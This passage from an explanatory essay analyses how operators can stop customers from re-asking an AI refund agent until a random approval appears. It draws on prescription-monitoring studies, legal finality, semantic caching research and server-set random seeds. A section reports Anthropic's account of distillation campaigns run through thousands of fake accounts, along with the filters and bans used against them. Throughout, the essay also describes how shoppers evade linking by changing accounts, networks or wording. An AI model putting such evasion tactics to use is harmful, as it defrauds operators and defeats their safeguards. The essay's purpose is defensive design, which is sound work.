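Recording can be too slow. In early 2012, New York's prescription database took 15 to 45 days to collect records, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *New York State considers real-time reporting of controlled-substances prescribing* (2012), so a patient could visit many doctors before the first entry appeared. State law now requires pharmacies to report in real time (Public.Law, *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 3343-A*). The databases also miss doctors' refusals, because pharmacies report only the drugs they dispense.

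Linking records tends to fail at state borders, because each state's database mainly covers drugs dispensed in that state. DNAinfo (2017) reported that New York began sharing records with New Jersey in 2016 to stop patients from filling the same prescription in both states.

Doctors often don't check prescription monitoring records. Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, note that fewer than one physician in ten created a login in the first year of Florida's voluntary program. Legally requiring them to check helps only partly. Minnesota requires a search before most opioid prescriptions but has little power to enforce this. Sacarny, Williamson and colleagues (2023), in *Prescription drug monitoring program use by opioid prescribers*, found that four in ten opioid prescribers there made no searches in a six-month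 period. They wrote 32% of the opioid prescriptions that patients filled.

### What changed when doctors had to look

Buchmueller and Carey tested whether requiring doctors to consult a database matters. They used 2007 to 2013 claims from a random 5% of people in Medicare's drug program, which serves older and disabled Americans. In those years, 17 states introduced a database that doctors could choose whether to consult, and ten began requiring doctors to consult one in at least some circumstances. They compared these states with others using difference-in-differences, the same method as in the Waco patent study.

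Buchmueller and Carey found no reduction in shopping where checking patients' prescription records was optional. When doctors were required to check, the share of opioid users with five or more prescribers in half a year fell by 8%, and the share with five or more pharmacies fell by 16%. Both groups were initially small, at 2.3% and 0.6% of opioid users, so the first drop amounts to about two opioid users in every thousand. The change was larger among people who had shopped before, whose use of five or more pharmacies fell by a quarter.

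The laws had no such effect on prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, which suggests that the result doesn't come from a general change in prescribing. However, patients in states with a mandate also seem to have obtained more of their opioids from doctors in other states. The evidence for this is weak, since the increase was about a third of a standard deviation and significant only at the 10% level. Opioid poisonings did not fall significantly either, which may be because some patients found other sources and others had been selling the pills rather than taking them.

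New York City saw a much larger drop. *Impact of a prescription drug monitoring program use mandate* (Bachhuber, Tuazon and colleagues, 2019) compares prescriptions in the state's database after the August 2013 mandate with the earlier trend. By the end of 2015, the rate of residents using five or more prescribers was 58% lower than the trend predicted. The rate for those who also used five or more pharmacies was 88% lower, and the rate of people paying with both cash and insurance was 50% lower.

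New York's mandate was among the broadest, covering all opioids and all patients, which may explain part of the difference from the 8% average. But the study had no comparison city, and pharmacies began reporting more often at about the same time. The database also covered only drugs dispensed in New York, so it would have missed New Yorkers who switched to pharmacies in New Jersey. The 58% estimate is also imprecise, corresponding to 17 fewer cases per 100,000 residents with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 31.

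### Alerts and hassle

A legal duty to check a patient's prescription record may be unnecessary if the record appears on the doctor's screen anyway. In the Australian state of Victoria, prescribing software commonly displays a red alert when a patient has seen four or more prescribers in 90 days. Picco, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Implementation*, found that the share of patients with that many prescribers fell by 15.4% as soon as the monitoring program started, while its use was still voluntary. The share didn't drop further when use became mandatory a year later, in April 2020, but the pandemic was disrupting medical care at the time.

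American mandates that doctors log in and search a prescription database before prescribing opioids reduce prescribing partly because the search is a hassle. In *Hassle Costs versus Information*, Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022) studied Kentucky's mandate in emergency departments and found that prescriptions fell even for patients with no recent opioid use. Because the database held nothing incriminating about these patients, they attributed that drop to the hassle of checking. They estimated that hassle explained 69% of the total decline in prescribing and information the other 31%.

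An AI agent's software can look up a customer in a fraction of a second, so a shop would get the effect of the information without the effect of the hassle. The information is more useful against shopping, because the largest declines in Kentucky were among patients with suspicious histories. Hassle also affects people who did nothing wrong. *How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients?*, which compares Kentucky with Indiana, found that the average prescriber treated a third fewer patients who were using several doctors or pharmacies, but also 12% fewer patients who needed only a single prescription.

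### A log that the software consults

If the refund shop logs every claim but staff read the log only at the end of the month, a customer who asks sixty times can still be paid. The log then does no more to stop shopping than a database that doctors ignore. The shop's software has to search the log before each decision and act on what it finds. It could add the earlier refusals to the text the model reads, but the model might still approve the claim. Blocking the claim or sending it to staff avoids relying on another random answer from the model.

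The software also has to record each claim when it arrives. If it waits until the claim is decided, a script can send sixty claims at once, and all sixty searches will find an empty log. A customer might also close the chat when a refusal seems likely, so the log needs to include unfinished attempts.

Suppose the software recognizes a share r of repeated claims and blocks them. The first try succeeds with probability p as before, but each later one succeeds with probability (1 − r)p. The chance of at least one approval in N tries is then

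1 − (1 − p)(1 − (1 − r)p)^(N − 1)

For the bad refund claim, with p = 5%, this gives:

| Share of repeats recognized | 20 tries | 60 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 95% |
| 50% | 41% | 79% |
| 90% | 14% | 29% |
| 99% | 6% | 8% |

Recognizing half of the repeats does little to stop a patient customer, because extra tries cost almost nothing. The table is also calculated as if every repeat were equally easy to recognize. In practice, someone who has found a way to look like a new customer will probably succeed each time, so r is close to zero for that person.

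### What a new account leaves behind

Opening a new account hides the old account's history but changes nothing else about the customer, so the operator can log several other details and compare them across accounts.

| What the operator logs | How a shopper can change it | Who else might match |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Open another one | People sharing a login |
| Payment method | Use another card | Members of a household |
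| Device | Use another phone or disguise the browser | Family members, library visitors |
| Network address | Switch to mobile data or a VPN, which hides the address | A whole office or university |
| Text of the request | Have a chatbot rewrite it | Buyers with the same complaint |

The software can compare requests by using a model to convert each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a reworded claim's embedding is usually close to the original's. But different people can also send similar claims, as fifty honest buyers might if a batch of kettles is faulty.

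Refund claims are easier to link than most requests because each one concerns a particular purchase. The customer can change everything in the table but still has to tell the shop which kettle broke. In *Marshall Amplification*, the list of defendants similarly linked the refiled cases. How well this works depends on which details the shop uses to match claims. A person asking for medical advice or a legal opinion doesn't have to supply an order number, so the operator has to rely on weaker clues.

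### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

The best public evidence on linking accounts comes from AI companies' attempts to stop rivals from copying their models. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often distill their own models, but a competitor can also use fake accounts to collect answers from another company's model.

In its February 2026 statement about roughly 24,000 such accounts, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's accounts were identifiable because they shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. In Moonshot's case, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

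A single request often contained nothing suspicious. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, as many honest customers' prompts do. Anthropic saw the pattern only because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. A refund shopper who sends twenty claims is much harder to spot, so a store can't rely on volume to detect one.

The three operations made 16 million exchanges before Anthropic stopped them, and MiniMax's accounted for most of these. It is also the only one that Anthropic describes as detected while still active. Anthropic had some warning of what MiniMax was building, but it couldn't take back the answers it had already sent.

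Anthropic said in February that it had built tools to find coordinated accounts, but an even larger operation began two months later. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. If all the accounts were active throughout, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A busy honest user could easily send that many, so a daily limit per account would have had to be very strict to stop the operation. NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting* mentions that OpenAI has made similar complaints about Chinese firms extracting data from ChatGPT.

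By October, Anthropic was reporting better results, estimating in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. These methods mainly protect the reasoning Claude writes out before answering, which is especially valuable for training. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a two-stage filter that blocks attempts to extract this reasoning, along with account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

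The filter screens requests by what they are meant to obtain, so opening a new account doesn't evade it. But the company introduced several measures together, and the 90 to 99% figure refers to harvested data, not to how many repeat customers Anthropic can recognize. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that some bans came less than two hours after an operation began, and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defenses will hold against new techniques. Two hours is fast for an operation that would otherwise run for weeks, but a script could finish sixty refund claims in a few minutes.

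### When honest customers look like shoppers

If repeated claims are rare, even a fairly accurate system can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 claims and 100 of them are repeats. If the system correctly identifies 90% of the repeats and wrongly matches 1% of the other claims, it flags 90 repeats and 99 honest first claims.

The shop could require two details to match, such as the device and the network address. This would avoid linking most honest customers who only share an office network, but a shopper could then avoid a match by changing just one of the two details.

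A simple rule can easily flag ordinary behavior. In the Australian study, Picco and colleagues found that 96% of the episodes in which a patient saw four or more prescribers took place within a single clinic. Many of those patients may just have seen whichever doctor was free. The records covered only about half of the area's clinics, so they probably missed some patients who went from one clinic to another.

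Anthropic says its filter's false positive rate is below 0.1%, so it could wrongly block up to a thousand of every million legitimate requests. Clubic points out that the company has charged for some blocked requests since September 24, so an honest developer may pay for the filter's mistake. A refund shop would do better to send flagged claims to staff than to refuse them automatically. That would also give a second review to the one honest claimant in ten whom the agent refuses by chance.

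### How long the shop can keep a log

A log has to keep each entry for at least as long as a customer can keep asking. If the shop accepts claims for 30 days but deletes each entry after a week, a patient customer can make five tries that each look like the first, which gives a bad claim a 23% chance of approval. New York's prescription reports go back one year, according to MetroPlus' *IMPORTANT REMINDER*, a New York health insurer's notice to doctors.

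Some AI companies will agree by contract not to store a business customer's prompts or answers. The AI company then has little to compare later, but a business customer such as a shop can still keep a log on its own servers. The shop could store the decision without the conversation, along with a keyed hash of the order number, a code that nobody can link to the order without the shop's secret key.

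Privacy law limits what else the shop can collect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats a network address or device identifier as personal data if a company could connect it to a person. Preventing fraud can be a valid reason to keep such data, but the company may keep only what it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. A shopper could try to clear the log between tries by asking the shop to delete their data, but the law lets the shop refuse if it has an overriding reason to keep the record. Health data have stronger protection, so a detailed log is harder to justify for a medical chatbot than for a refund agent.

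The methods that reveal a shopper also reveal people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reported an X user's remark that this sounded like an admission that Anthropic could easily identify its users.

### Companies that don't share their logs

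Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic or through other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic found that sellers of unauthorized access spread their traffic over both, so each company sees only part of the activity, much as a state may have records of only some prescriptions for a patient who crosses state lines to get opioids. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, although Anthropic believes that antitrust rules make this harder.

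Sharing records is even harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A customer who wants a favorable opinion on a contract could put the same question to ten companies running the same model, and none of them would know that the customer had asked the others. A shop whose AI agent handles refunds doesn't have this problem, because only that agent can approve them.

### Undoing a decision afterwards

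If the shop can't recognize a repeat claim before approving it, it may still be able to cancel the refund. It could hold approved refunds for three days while slower software compares them with earlier claims and staff check the doubtful ones. An approval that follows 19 refusals for the same kettle would be easy to spot. The delay matters because money already sent to a customer's card is much harder to get back.

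Cancelling refunds saves the shop money but hardly discourages anyone from trying. Let d be the share of wrongly approved refunds that the shop cancels. A customer who keeps asking until the first approval then gains, on average,

(1 − d)v − c/p

If the shop cancels 90% of these refunds, it loses an average of $6 per bad claim instead of $60. The customer still gains $5.80 on average, because the twenty tries cost only 20 cents. To make a bad claim unprofitable, the shop would have to cancel more than 299 out of every 300.

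None of this helps once the agent has given away information. If a clinic's agent refuses 19 times to reveal another patient's test results and then reveals them on the twentieth try, the person still knows them after the chat is deleted. A company can replace a leaked password or cancel a leaked discount code, but it can't replace or cancel a medical history. An agent with access to such records therefore needs the check before it answers, just as a doctor needs to see a patient's history before prescribing the pills.

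## Precedent, final decisions and stored first answers

Once the refund shop recognizes a repeated claim, it can give the same answer as before. Courts hold people to earlier answers in two ways. Precedent makes judges decide similar cases the same way, even when the parties are unrelated. Finality stops a party who loses a case from bringing it again. Lawyers call its main form claim preclusion, or res judicata.

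In *Great Lakes Insurance SE v. Crabtree*, a May 2026 ruling reproduced by FindLaw, a judge ended an insurer's third suit over the same claim. After a fire damaged a boat, Great Lakes sued the owners in Montana for a ruling that it owed them nothing. It dropped that suit by agreement with the owners, sued again in Florida the next day, dropped the second suit too, and filed a third in Montana. The third suit later moved to Florida, where the judge ended it under Rule 41. The rule lets a plaintiff drop a claim once and sue again, but it treats a second dismissal of the same claim as a decision on the merits.

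Great Lakes appealed, arguing that its first dismissal shouldn't count because both sides had agreed to it. The Eleventh Circuit held that the rule contains no such exception, so finality barred the insurer from bringing the claim again. To interpret the rule, the court relied on precedent from two Supreme Court decisions in unrelated disputes. It declined to follow the appeals court for New York, which had made an exception in a similar case. It was free to do so because federal appeals courts don't bind one another.

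The two-dismissal rule lets a plaintiff drop a suit and refile it once to try for a different judge, but dropping the second suit ends the claim. Filing several suits at once doesn't get around the rule. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, rejected an argument that the rule exempts suits that were already pending when the plaintiff dropped the earlier ones. But the rule only covers the same claim, so lawyers who find new plaintiffs generally start with no dismissals counted against them.

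In *Respondents' Post-Hearing Brief* (2023), Eagan and Doss, the lawyers whom Burke later reprimanded in Alabama, point to two milder remedies. If a plaintiff drops a case and sues the same defendant again, a judge may order the plaintiff to pay the costs of the first case, and a court may send the new case back to the first judge. Eagan and Doss argue that if refiling calls for any remedy, it should be reassignment rather than punishment.

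### Agents with an unclear policy

By default, an AI agent without memory has no precedents to follow and can't treat its earlier decisions as final. It doesn't see how it ruled on other customers' kettles, or that it has already refused a refund for this one. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) lists precedent, audits and rules for passing a case to a superior among the safeguards that human organizations have developed over decades and that agents may lack.

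The study tested four models on 400 invented return requests that depend on unclear wording in Amazon's return policy. For example, the policy accepts items in unused condition without saying what counts as unused. Each model could grant a full or partial refund, offer a replacement, refuse, or pass the case to a person, among other outcomes. All four models reached the same outcome on only 4.2% of the requests, and they reached four different outcomes on 13.3%.

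The researchers also ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios. Two runs of GPT-4.1 agreed 69.5% of the time, compared with 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Agreement averaged 45% across all four models, so a second run changed the outcome more often than not.

Some of this variation came from the simulated customer, another model that worded its messages differently in each run. That hardly matters for a study of shopping, since real customers also vary their wording. The researchers chose these cases for their ambiguity, which is a bigger limitation. Two people who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the cases also disagreed a good deal. Ordinary refund claims should get more consistent answers than these did.

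### How a stored first answer works

A shop can add finality with a few lines of ordinary software around the model:

1. When a claim arrives, the software builds a case key, the information it uses to decide whether two requests are the same case.
2. It looks for that key in a table of earlier decisions.
3. If the key is there, the software returns the saved decision and doesn't run the model.
4. If the key is missing, the software reserves it, runs the model, saves the decision and sends it to the customer.

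Reserving the key first, like logging each claim on arrival, stops simultaneous copies. Programmers call the whole procedure caching and normally use it to save money. With a perfect key, the bad claim's chance of approval stays at 5%.

A key can fail to match a repeated claim, in which case the model runs on it again, or it can match the wrong claim, in which case a customer gets the answer to somebody else's. How often each error happens depends on what the key contains.

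| Case key | Same claim, reworded | Same text, new account | Similar claim from another buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Fresh run | Stored answer | Fresh run, unless the text is identical |
| Similarity of meaning | Often the stored answer | Stored answer | Often the other buyer's answer |
| Order number and item | Stored answer | Stored answer | Fresh run |

An exact-text key stops only people who resend a claim unchanged, because adding a comma makes a new key. It can also produce false matches when two buyers write only "my kettle is broken".

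### Matching by meaning

A semantic cache instead compares embeddings to find the most similar earlier request, and reuses its answer if the similarity is above a cutoff. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, Basu (2026) gives an example where two different requests, "check email" and "send email", have a similarity of 0.91, while two phrasings of one request reach only 0.65. No cutoff can accept the second pair and reject the first. With a cutoff of 0.85, a cache in Basu's test reused an answer for 5.6% of requests, and about 15% of the reused answers were wrong.

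Other systems do better on easier material. Ghaffari, Bahranifard and Akbari (2025), in *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems*, combined two embedding models and tested them on pairs of questions from the website Quora. Their cache matched 92% of the pairs that meant the same thing, but also 15% of those that didn't. If the refund shop recognized 92% of repeats, a bad claim would have a 25% chance of approval over sixty tries instead of 95%. But the shop would compare each new claim with thousands of stored ones, which creates more chances for a false match.

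Small differences in wording matter even in artificial tests. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports that its cache answered 97% of synthetic prompts, with about 2% wrong answers, when only the details filled into a fixed sentence varied. When the verbs varied too, the cache answered 84% and errors increased.

InfoQ published a test by engineers who built a system for answering bank customers' questions. One business owner who no longer wanted an account got instructions for cancelling automatic payments. The engineers sent 1,000 queries through seven embedding models. At the default similarity cutoff, 19% to 99% of all queries got a wrong stored answer, depending on the model. Adjusting the cutoff for each model lowered the range to 13% to 27%.

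Changing what the cache contained helped more. The engineers preloaded it with 100 standard questions and answers and 300 deliberately confusing near misses, and kept out vague and misspelled queries. The best model then gave a wrong stored answer to 3.8% of all queries, which was about one in twenty of the queries it answered from the cache. A refund shop can't easily copy this because it doesn't know the right answers to its claims in advance.

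A stricter cutoff reduces false matches but misses more repeats. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) found that the cache answered 23.2% of search queries at a cutoff of 0.97 and 8.6% at 0.99. Even at 0.99, the worst run across their five query sets had five times as many wrong answers as their tightest limit allowed.

Their own system, Surplus, adjusts how readily it reuses answers based on its past errors. It stayed within every error limit they tried, but with a limit of 1%, it answered only 6.9% of the search queries from the cache, although about 70% had at least one paraphrase among the others. That trade-off is sensible for a company trying to save money, because a miss means paying for one extra run of the model. For the refund shop, a miss gives the customer another chance to win $60, so the shop needs both few misses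 and few false matches.

Standard tests can mislead a shop about which model to use. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (Baral, Ralev and colleagues, 2026) examined two models that were good at ranking matching pairs above others. When the models had to pick a stored answer and decide whether to use it, they kept only 36% and 23% of their scores, while a perfect model would have kept about 81%.

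Another language model could check whether two claims are really the same before the cache reuses an answer. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) points out that this adds a model call to many requests, and that the checker sometimes matches claims that differ and sometimes fails to match claims that are the same. The shop could afford a few more cents per claim. But if the checker's answers vary, each rewording gives a repeated claim another chance to be treated as new.

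Matching questions by similarity is especially risky when one detail decides the case. InfoQ's engineers found that "How do I buy stocks after hours?" matched the general question about buying stocks. A claim for a kettle that broke after 29 days would probably look almost identical to one for a kettle that broke after 31, but under a 30-day policy they need opposite answers.

### Using the order number

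The purchase links a customer's claims in the log, and it is also a better key for stored answers than the text of the claim. The order number and the item stay the same when the customer rewords the claim or switches accounts, much as a worker's passport number stays the same across employers in the visa lottery. If somebody invents an order number, the shop will find no order to refund.

The key should leave out anything the customer can freely change. If it included the reason for the return, a customer could say first that the kettle leaks, then that it is the wrong color, then that it arrived late, and get a new run each time. With five reasons, a bad claim would have a 23% chance of approval. Courts face the same tactic and generally don't let a losing plaintiff sue again over the same events under a new legal theory.

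How the software gets the key also matters. Basu built a program that sorts requests by action and target, and it was right 91% of the time with eight kinds of request but only 55% with a harder set of twenty. Basu argues that a key needs consistency more than accuracy. A program that files email requests under the wrong label will still find the earlier answer, unless it switches between labels. A shop can avoid the problem by having customers pick the item from a list of what they ordered.

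If an order contains two kettles, each needs its own key, or a refund for one would block a claim for the other. The shop must also check that the person asking is entitled to claim for that order. Otherwise a stranger who guessed the order number could get a refusal saved under it, and the real buyer would be stuck with that refusal.

An insurance policy number or the case number of a benefits application can serve as a key in the same way. Requests for open-ended advice have no such key. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous can change the patient's age or say they're asking for a friend, and the operator can't check either. A false match can also do harm, because chest pain after exercise and chest pain after a meal may get similar embeddings but can need very different advice.

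### What happens to honest customers

A stored first answer makes the agent's mistakes permanent, including its refusal of one good claim in ten. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims, 900 of them good, if every refused customer uses every chance the rule allows. As before, the assumptions are that runs are independent and that all claims of one kind have the same approval chance. In the last row, staff decide 98% of the disputed claims correctly.

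| Rule | Good claims refused, of 900 | Bad claims approved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 fresh answers | 0 | 95 |
| First answer is final | 90 | 5 |
| Second answer is final | 9 | 10 |
| Majority of five runs is final | 8 | 0.1 |
| First answer, then one staff review | 2 | 7 |

Allowing one retry gets refunds for 81 honest customers who would otherwise be denied, and costs the shop about five more bad refunds, or $285. Most shops could easily accept that trade. A single retry is also close to what the two-dismissal rule gives a plaintiff.

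A majority vote seems even better. The software runs the model five times on the first request, saves the more common answer, and never shows the customer the separate results. With Claude Opus 5.5, this costs 19 cents, based on the earlier estimate of 3.8 cents per decision.

However, the vote relies heavily on mistakes being random. If the agent approves a particular bad claim 60% of the time, a majority of five approves it 68% of the time. And if the agent always misreads the same tenth of good claims, 90 honest customers get a refusal under every rule in the table except staff review. An operator should use repeated test runs to check for such consistent mistakes before choosing a rule.

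### Appeal instead of another try

Courts deal with wrong decisions through appeals. In *Great Lakes*, the Montana judge let the third lawsuit continue, blaming the earlier dismissals on the boat owners' tactics. After the case moved, the Florida judge considered the same question and ended the suit. The appeals court settled the disagreement by reviewing the case's history and explaining which judge was right.

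An appeal is like asking again in that it can change the outcome. But the reviewing court knows what the first judge decided and why, and the losing side has to say what was wrong with that decision. The appeals court's decision then replaces the first one, so the winner can't pick whichever ruling it prefers. In *Great Lakes*, the appeals court decided the legal question without deferring to the first judge.

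To offer something similar, the refund shop would have to save the customer's messages and photos, the policy at the time, and the agent's reasons along with its answer, because the reviewer needs them. The customer should have to point out a mistake or add evidence. The shop can then allow one review per case key and save the result in place of the first answer.

In the example with 1,000 claims, staff would get up to 185 cases to review, 95 of them from customers with bad claims. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 15 hours. The shop could reduce the staff's work by having a stronger model do the first review, but a model given the earlier refusal may repeat it.

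*MemDev-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence of this from programming. It looked at tasks that agents had solved in all three runs without any memory of past work. With such a memory, some runs failed, and a manual check traced 115 failures to it. The agents tended to follow a past solution without checking whether it fit the new task. Hiding the refusal from the reviewing model would avoid that problem, but the review would then just be a second try.

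### When a lucky approval is saved

A system can store a wrong approval as easily as a wrong refusal. If it stores decisions by order number, a wrong approval costs the refund shop $60 once, but a semantic cache can give the same approval to everyone who sends a similar claim. AWS's *Overview of semantic caching*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, presents this sharing as an advantage because people with the same question get a consistent answer. That is true for questions about opening hours, but with refunds it means a customer can receive a decision, right or wrong, that was made on a stranger's claim.

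Suppose 1,000 customers make the same bad claim about kettles that broke just after the return period. If the agent decides each claim separately, it approves about 50 of them, which costs the shop $3,000. If everyone gets the first customer's answer, the shop pays nothing 95% of the time and $60,000 the other 5%. The average loss is the same, but it now depends on a single decision.

Shoppers can also raise the average. Someone who tried sixty wordings, each different enough to miss the cache, would have a 95% chance of getting at least one approval saved. If they posted the successful wording online, anyone could copy it and get a refund on the first try.

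Some agents look up similar past cases before deciding, which is closer to how precedent works in court. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how mistakes spread this way. The agent retrieves a wrong record, follows it, and saves its own wrong result as another record. In one experiment, the researchers added errors to the initial memory of a driving agent, and its performance dropped quickly within 500 runs.

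In an example from *Hippo* (2026), an agent had to list a user's software projects with more than 100 stars (a measure of popularity), and there were none. The system saved a lesson from this task, which was to answer "N/A" when no project passed the threshold. In three related tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and answered "N/A" even though suitable projects existed, and it failed all eight attempts at each task.

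After the developers changed how the system wrote lessons, the same three tasks succeeded every time. They had changed two things, so the comparison doesn't show which change fixed the problem. Deleting a bad record may not be enough, because later records can build on it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes this as a possible feedback loop.

It is hard to tell whether a single success was luck. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a proposal to use a separate check to decide which successes an agent may store and reuse. At the refund shop, an approval could settle only the customer's own claim until a staff member agrees that it should guide other cases.

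Staff could then turn the decision into a clearer policy. Borkakoty and colleagues tried this on 80 of their scenarios by adding text that settled the unclear points. The agents' average scores improved on every measure, including how well they followed the policy. Dictating the result worked less well, because it forced some agents into decisions that contradicted their reasoning. Another model assigned the scores, which measure the quality of the agents' work, so it is unclear how much the clearer policy would reduce disagreement between runs.

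### New facts, expiry and new models

A stored refusal can be right when the agent makes it and wrong a week later. For example, the agent might refuse the return of a working kettle that later starts to leak. The shop should reopen the case for new evidence it can check, such as a technician's report, but not for a new description of the same kettle. Federal courts can similarly reopen a judgment when important new evidence turns up.

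Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, studied stored answers that go out of date. Many agents score each stored answer, adding a point when it proves right and subtracting a point when it proves wrong. If a change of facts lowers an answer's accuracy from 95% to 75%, the answer still gains half a point per use on average, so the system may never remove it. In that example, a failure should count about seven times as much as a success. When the researchers edited facts during a test, two common scoring methods left about half of 156 outdated answers in use at the end, compared with 2% for a method that weighted failures properly.

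These methods only work if someone finds out whether each answer was right, and a shop rarely does. But a shop knows when it changes its policy, so it can mark the decisions that the change affects. It should judge each purchase by the policy in force when it was made. Otherwise customers could wait for a more generous policy and ask again.

Caching software may also delete decisions the shop still needs, because caches often save space by removing entries that nobody has used recently. That is harmless when the aim is to save money, but here it means the next repeat gets a fresh run. The stored decisions, like the log, have to last for the whole claim period.

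Operators change models often, and many caches start empty when they do. If a shop switched models four times during a customer's 30-day claim period, the customer could submit a bad claim to five models and have a 23% chance of approval, assuming each model approved it 5% of the time. Keeping the old answers prevents this, but it also keeps mistakes that a better model would correct. The shop could instead run the new model once on every stored refusal and write to the customers whose answers changed. That would also help honest customers who had accepted a wrong refusal.

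## Server control of the random seed

To use stored first answers, the refund shop has to keep a table of decisions for as long as customers can ask. It could instead make the agent reach the same decision every time. Software generates a model's random choices from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always leads to the same choices. The shop's server could compute the seed from the case key:

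seed = hash(secret ‖ case key)

The symbol ‖ means the software joins the two parts end to end. The secret is a long random number that only the shop knows, because otherwise anyone who guessed the formula could work out their own seed. A customer who resends a claim from a new account then gets the same random choices and, if nothing else has changed, the same answer. Even sixty copies sent at once would all get the same answer, so a bad claim would still have a 5% chance of approval.

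### Choosing a token with fixed noise

At each step a model gives every token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, write out the method that most current software uses to pick one, called the Gumbel-max rule. The software adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token i with the largest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

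Here ℓ is the score, T the temperature and g the noise. The software gets each g by drawing a number u between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u). With noise of this shape, each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. The seed determines all the noise, so once the seed is fixed, the choice of tokens is no longer random.

Suppose the refund agent decides in a single word, at a temperature of 1. For a bad claim, odds of 19 to 1 against approval correspond to a score of 2.94 for "deny" and 0 for "approve". Two orders with different seeds might go like this:

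| Order and word | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, "deny" | 2.94 | 0.09 | 3.03 |
| Order A, "approve" | 0 | 3.90 | **3.90** |
| Order B, "deny" | 2.94 | 1.00 | **3.94** |
| Order B, "approve" | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The owner of order A gets a refund and the owner of order B doesn't, however often either of them asks.

The noise sets a pass mark for each order. For order A, the agent approves any wording that the model gives more than a 2.2% chance of approval, and for order B the mark is 38%. Over many orders the marks spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so a bad claim with a 5% chance of approval still succeeds on one order in twenty. If a customer sends sixty wordings for one order and each has a 5% chance, all sixty get the same answer, so rewording helps only if it raises the chance above the mark.

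Fixing the seed works only for an agent that decides in its first word. An agent that reasons in writing makes hundreds of random choices before it decides, and changing one word in the claim can alter an early choice. The text then differs from that point on, so the same random numbers are applied to different sets of possible words. Each rewording is therefore almost a fresh try, even with the same seed.

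### Who can set the seed

A seed that the customer can set gives no protection. The customer can try seed 1, then seed 2, and so on, and each new seed gives another chance at a favorable decision.

Some companies that sell access to models let developers set a seed. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its Chat Completions interface, lists an optional seed as a beta feature. OpenAI makes a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed and settings, but doesn't guarantee it. Each response includes a fingerprint of the system that produced it, so developers can notice when the system changes. Microsoft's *reproducible output* describes the same feature for its own cloud service and warns that allowing longer answers generally makes them less repeatable. In the refund example, the shop is the developer, so it can set the seed and ignore any seed that a customer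 includes in a request.

The shop may not be able to rely on setting a seed with the newest models. According to an answer in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, the seed works only through Chat Completions. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that its latest models can use tools only through a different interface, Responses. An agent that pays refunds itself therefore probably can't use a seed. The shop could get around this by asking for the decision through Chat Completions and having ordinary software make the payment. But a user in another forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, describes the Chat Completions seed as deprecated too, although OpenAI's reference page doesn't.

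Developers are also losing other controls over randomness. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores one.

An organization that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has full control of the random seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, accepts a seed with each request and computes the Gumbel noise from it.

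### Why identical requests still diverge

The seed fixes the noise, but the scores also have to be the same, and on a busy server they often aren't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

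A customer's scores depend slightly on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. The server processes several customers' requests together, and the software adds numbers in an order that suits the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced the variation to this batching. A common earlier explanation was that a graphics chip runs many calculations in parallel and uses the results in whatever order they finish. The paper showed that this is mostly wrong, since the same multiplication on the same data gave identical results a thousand times in a row.

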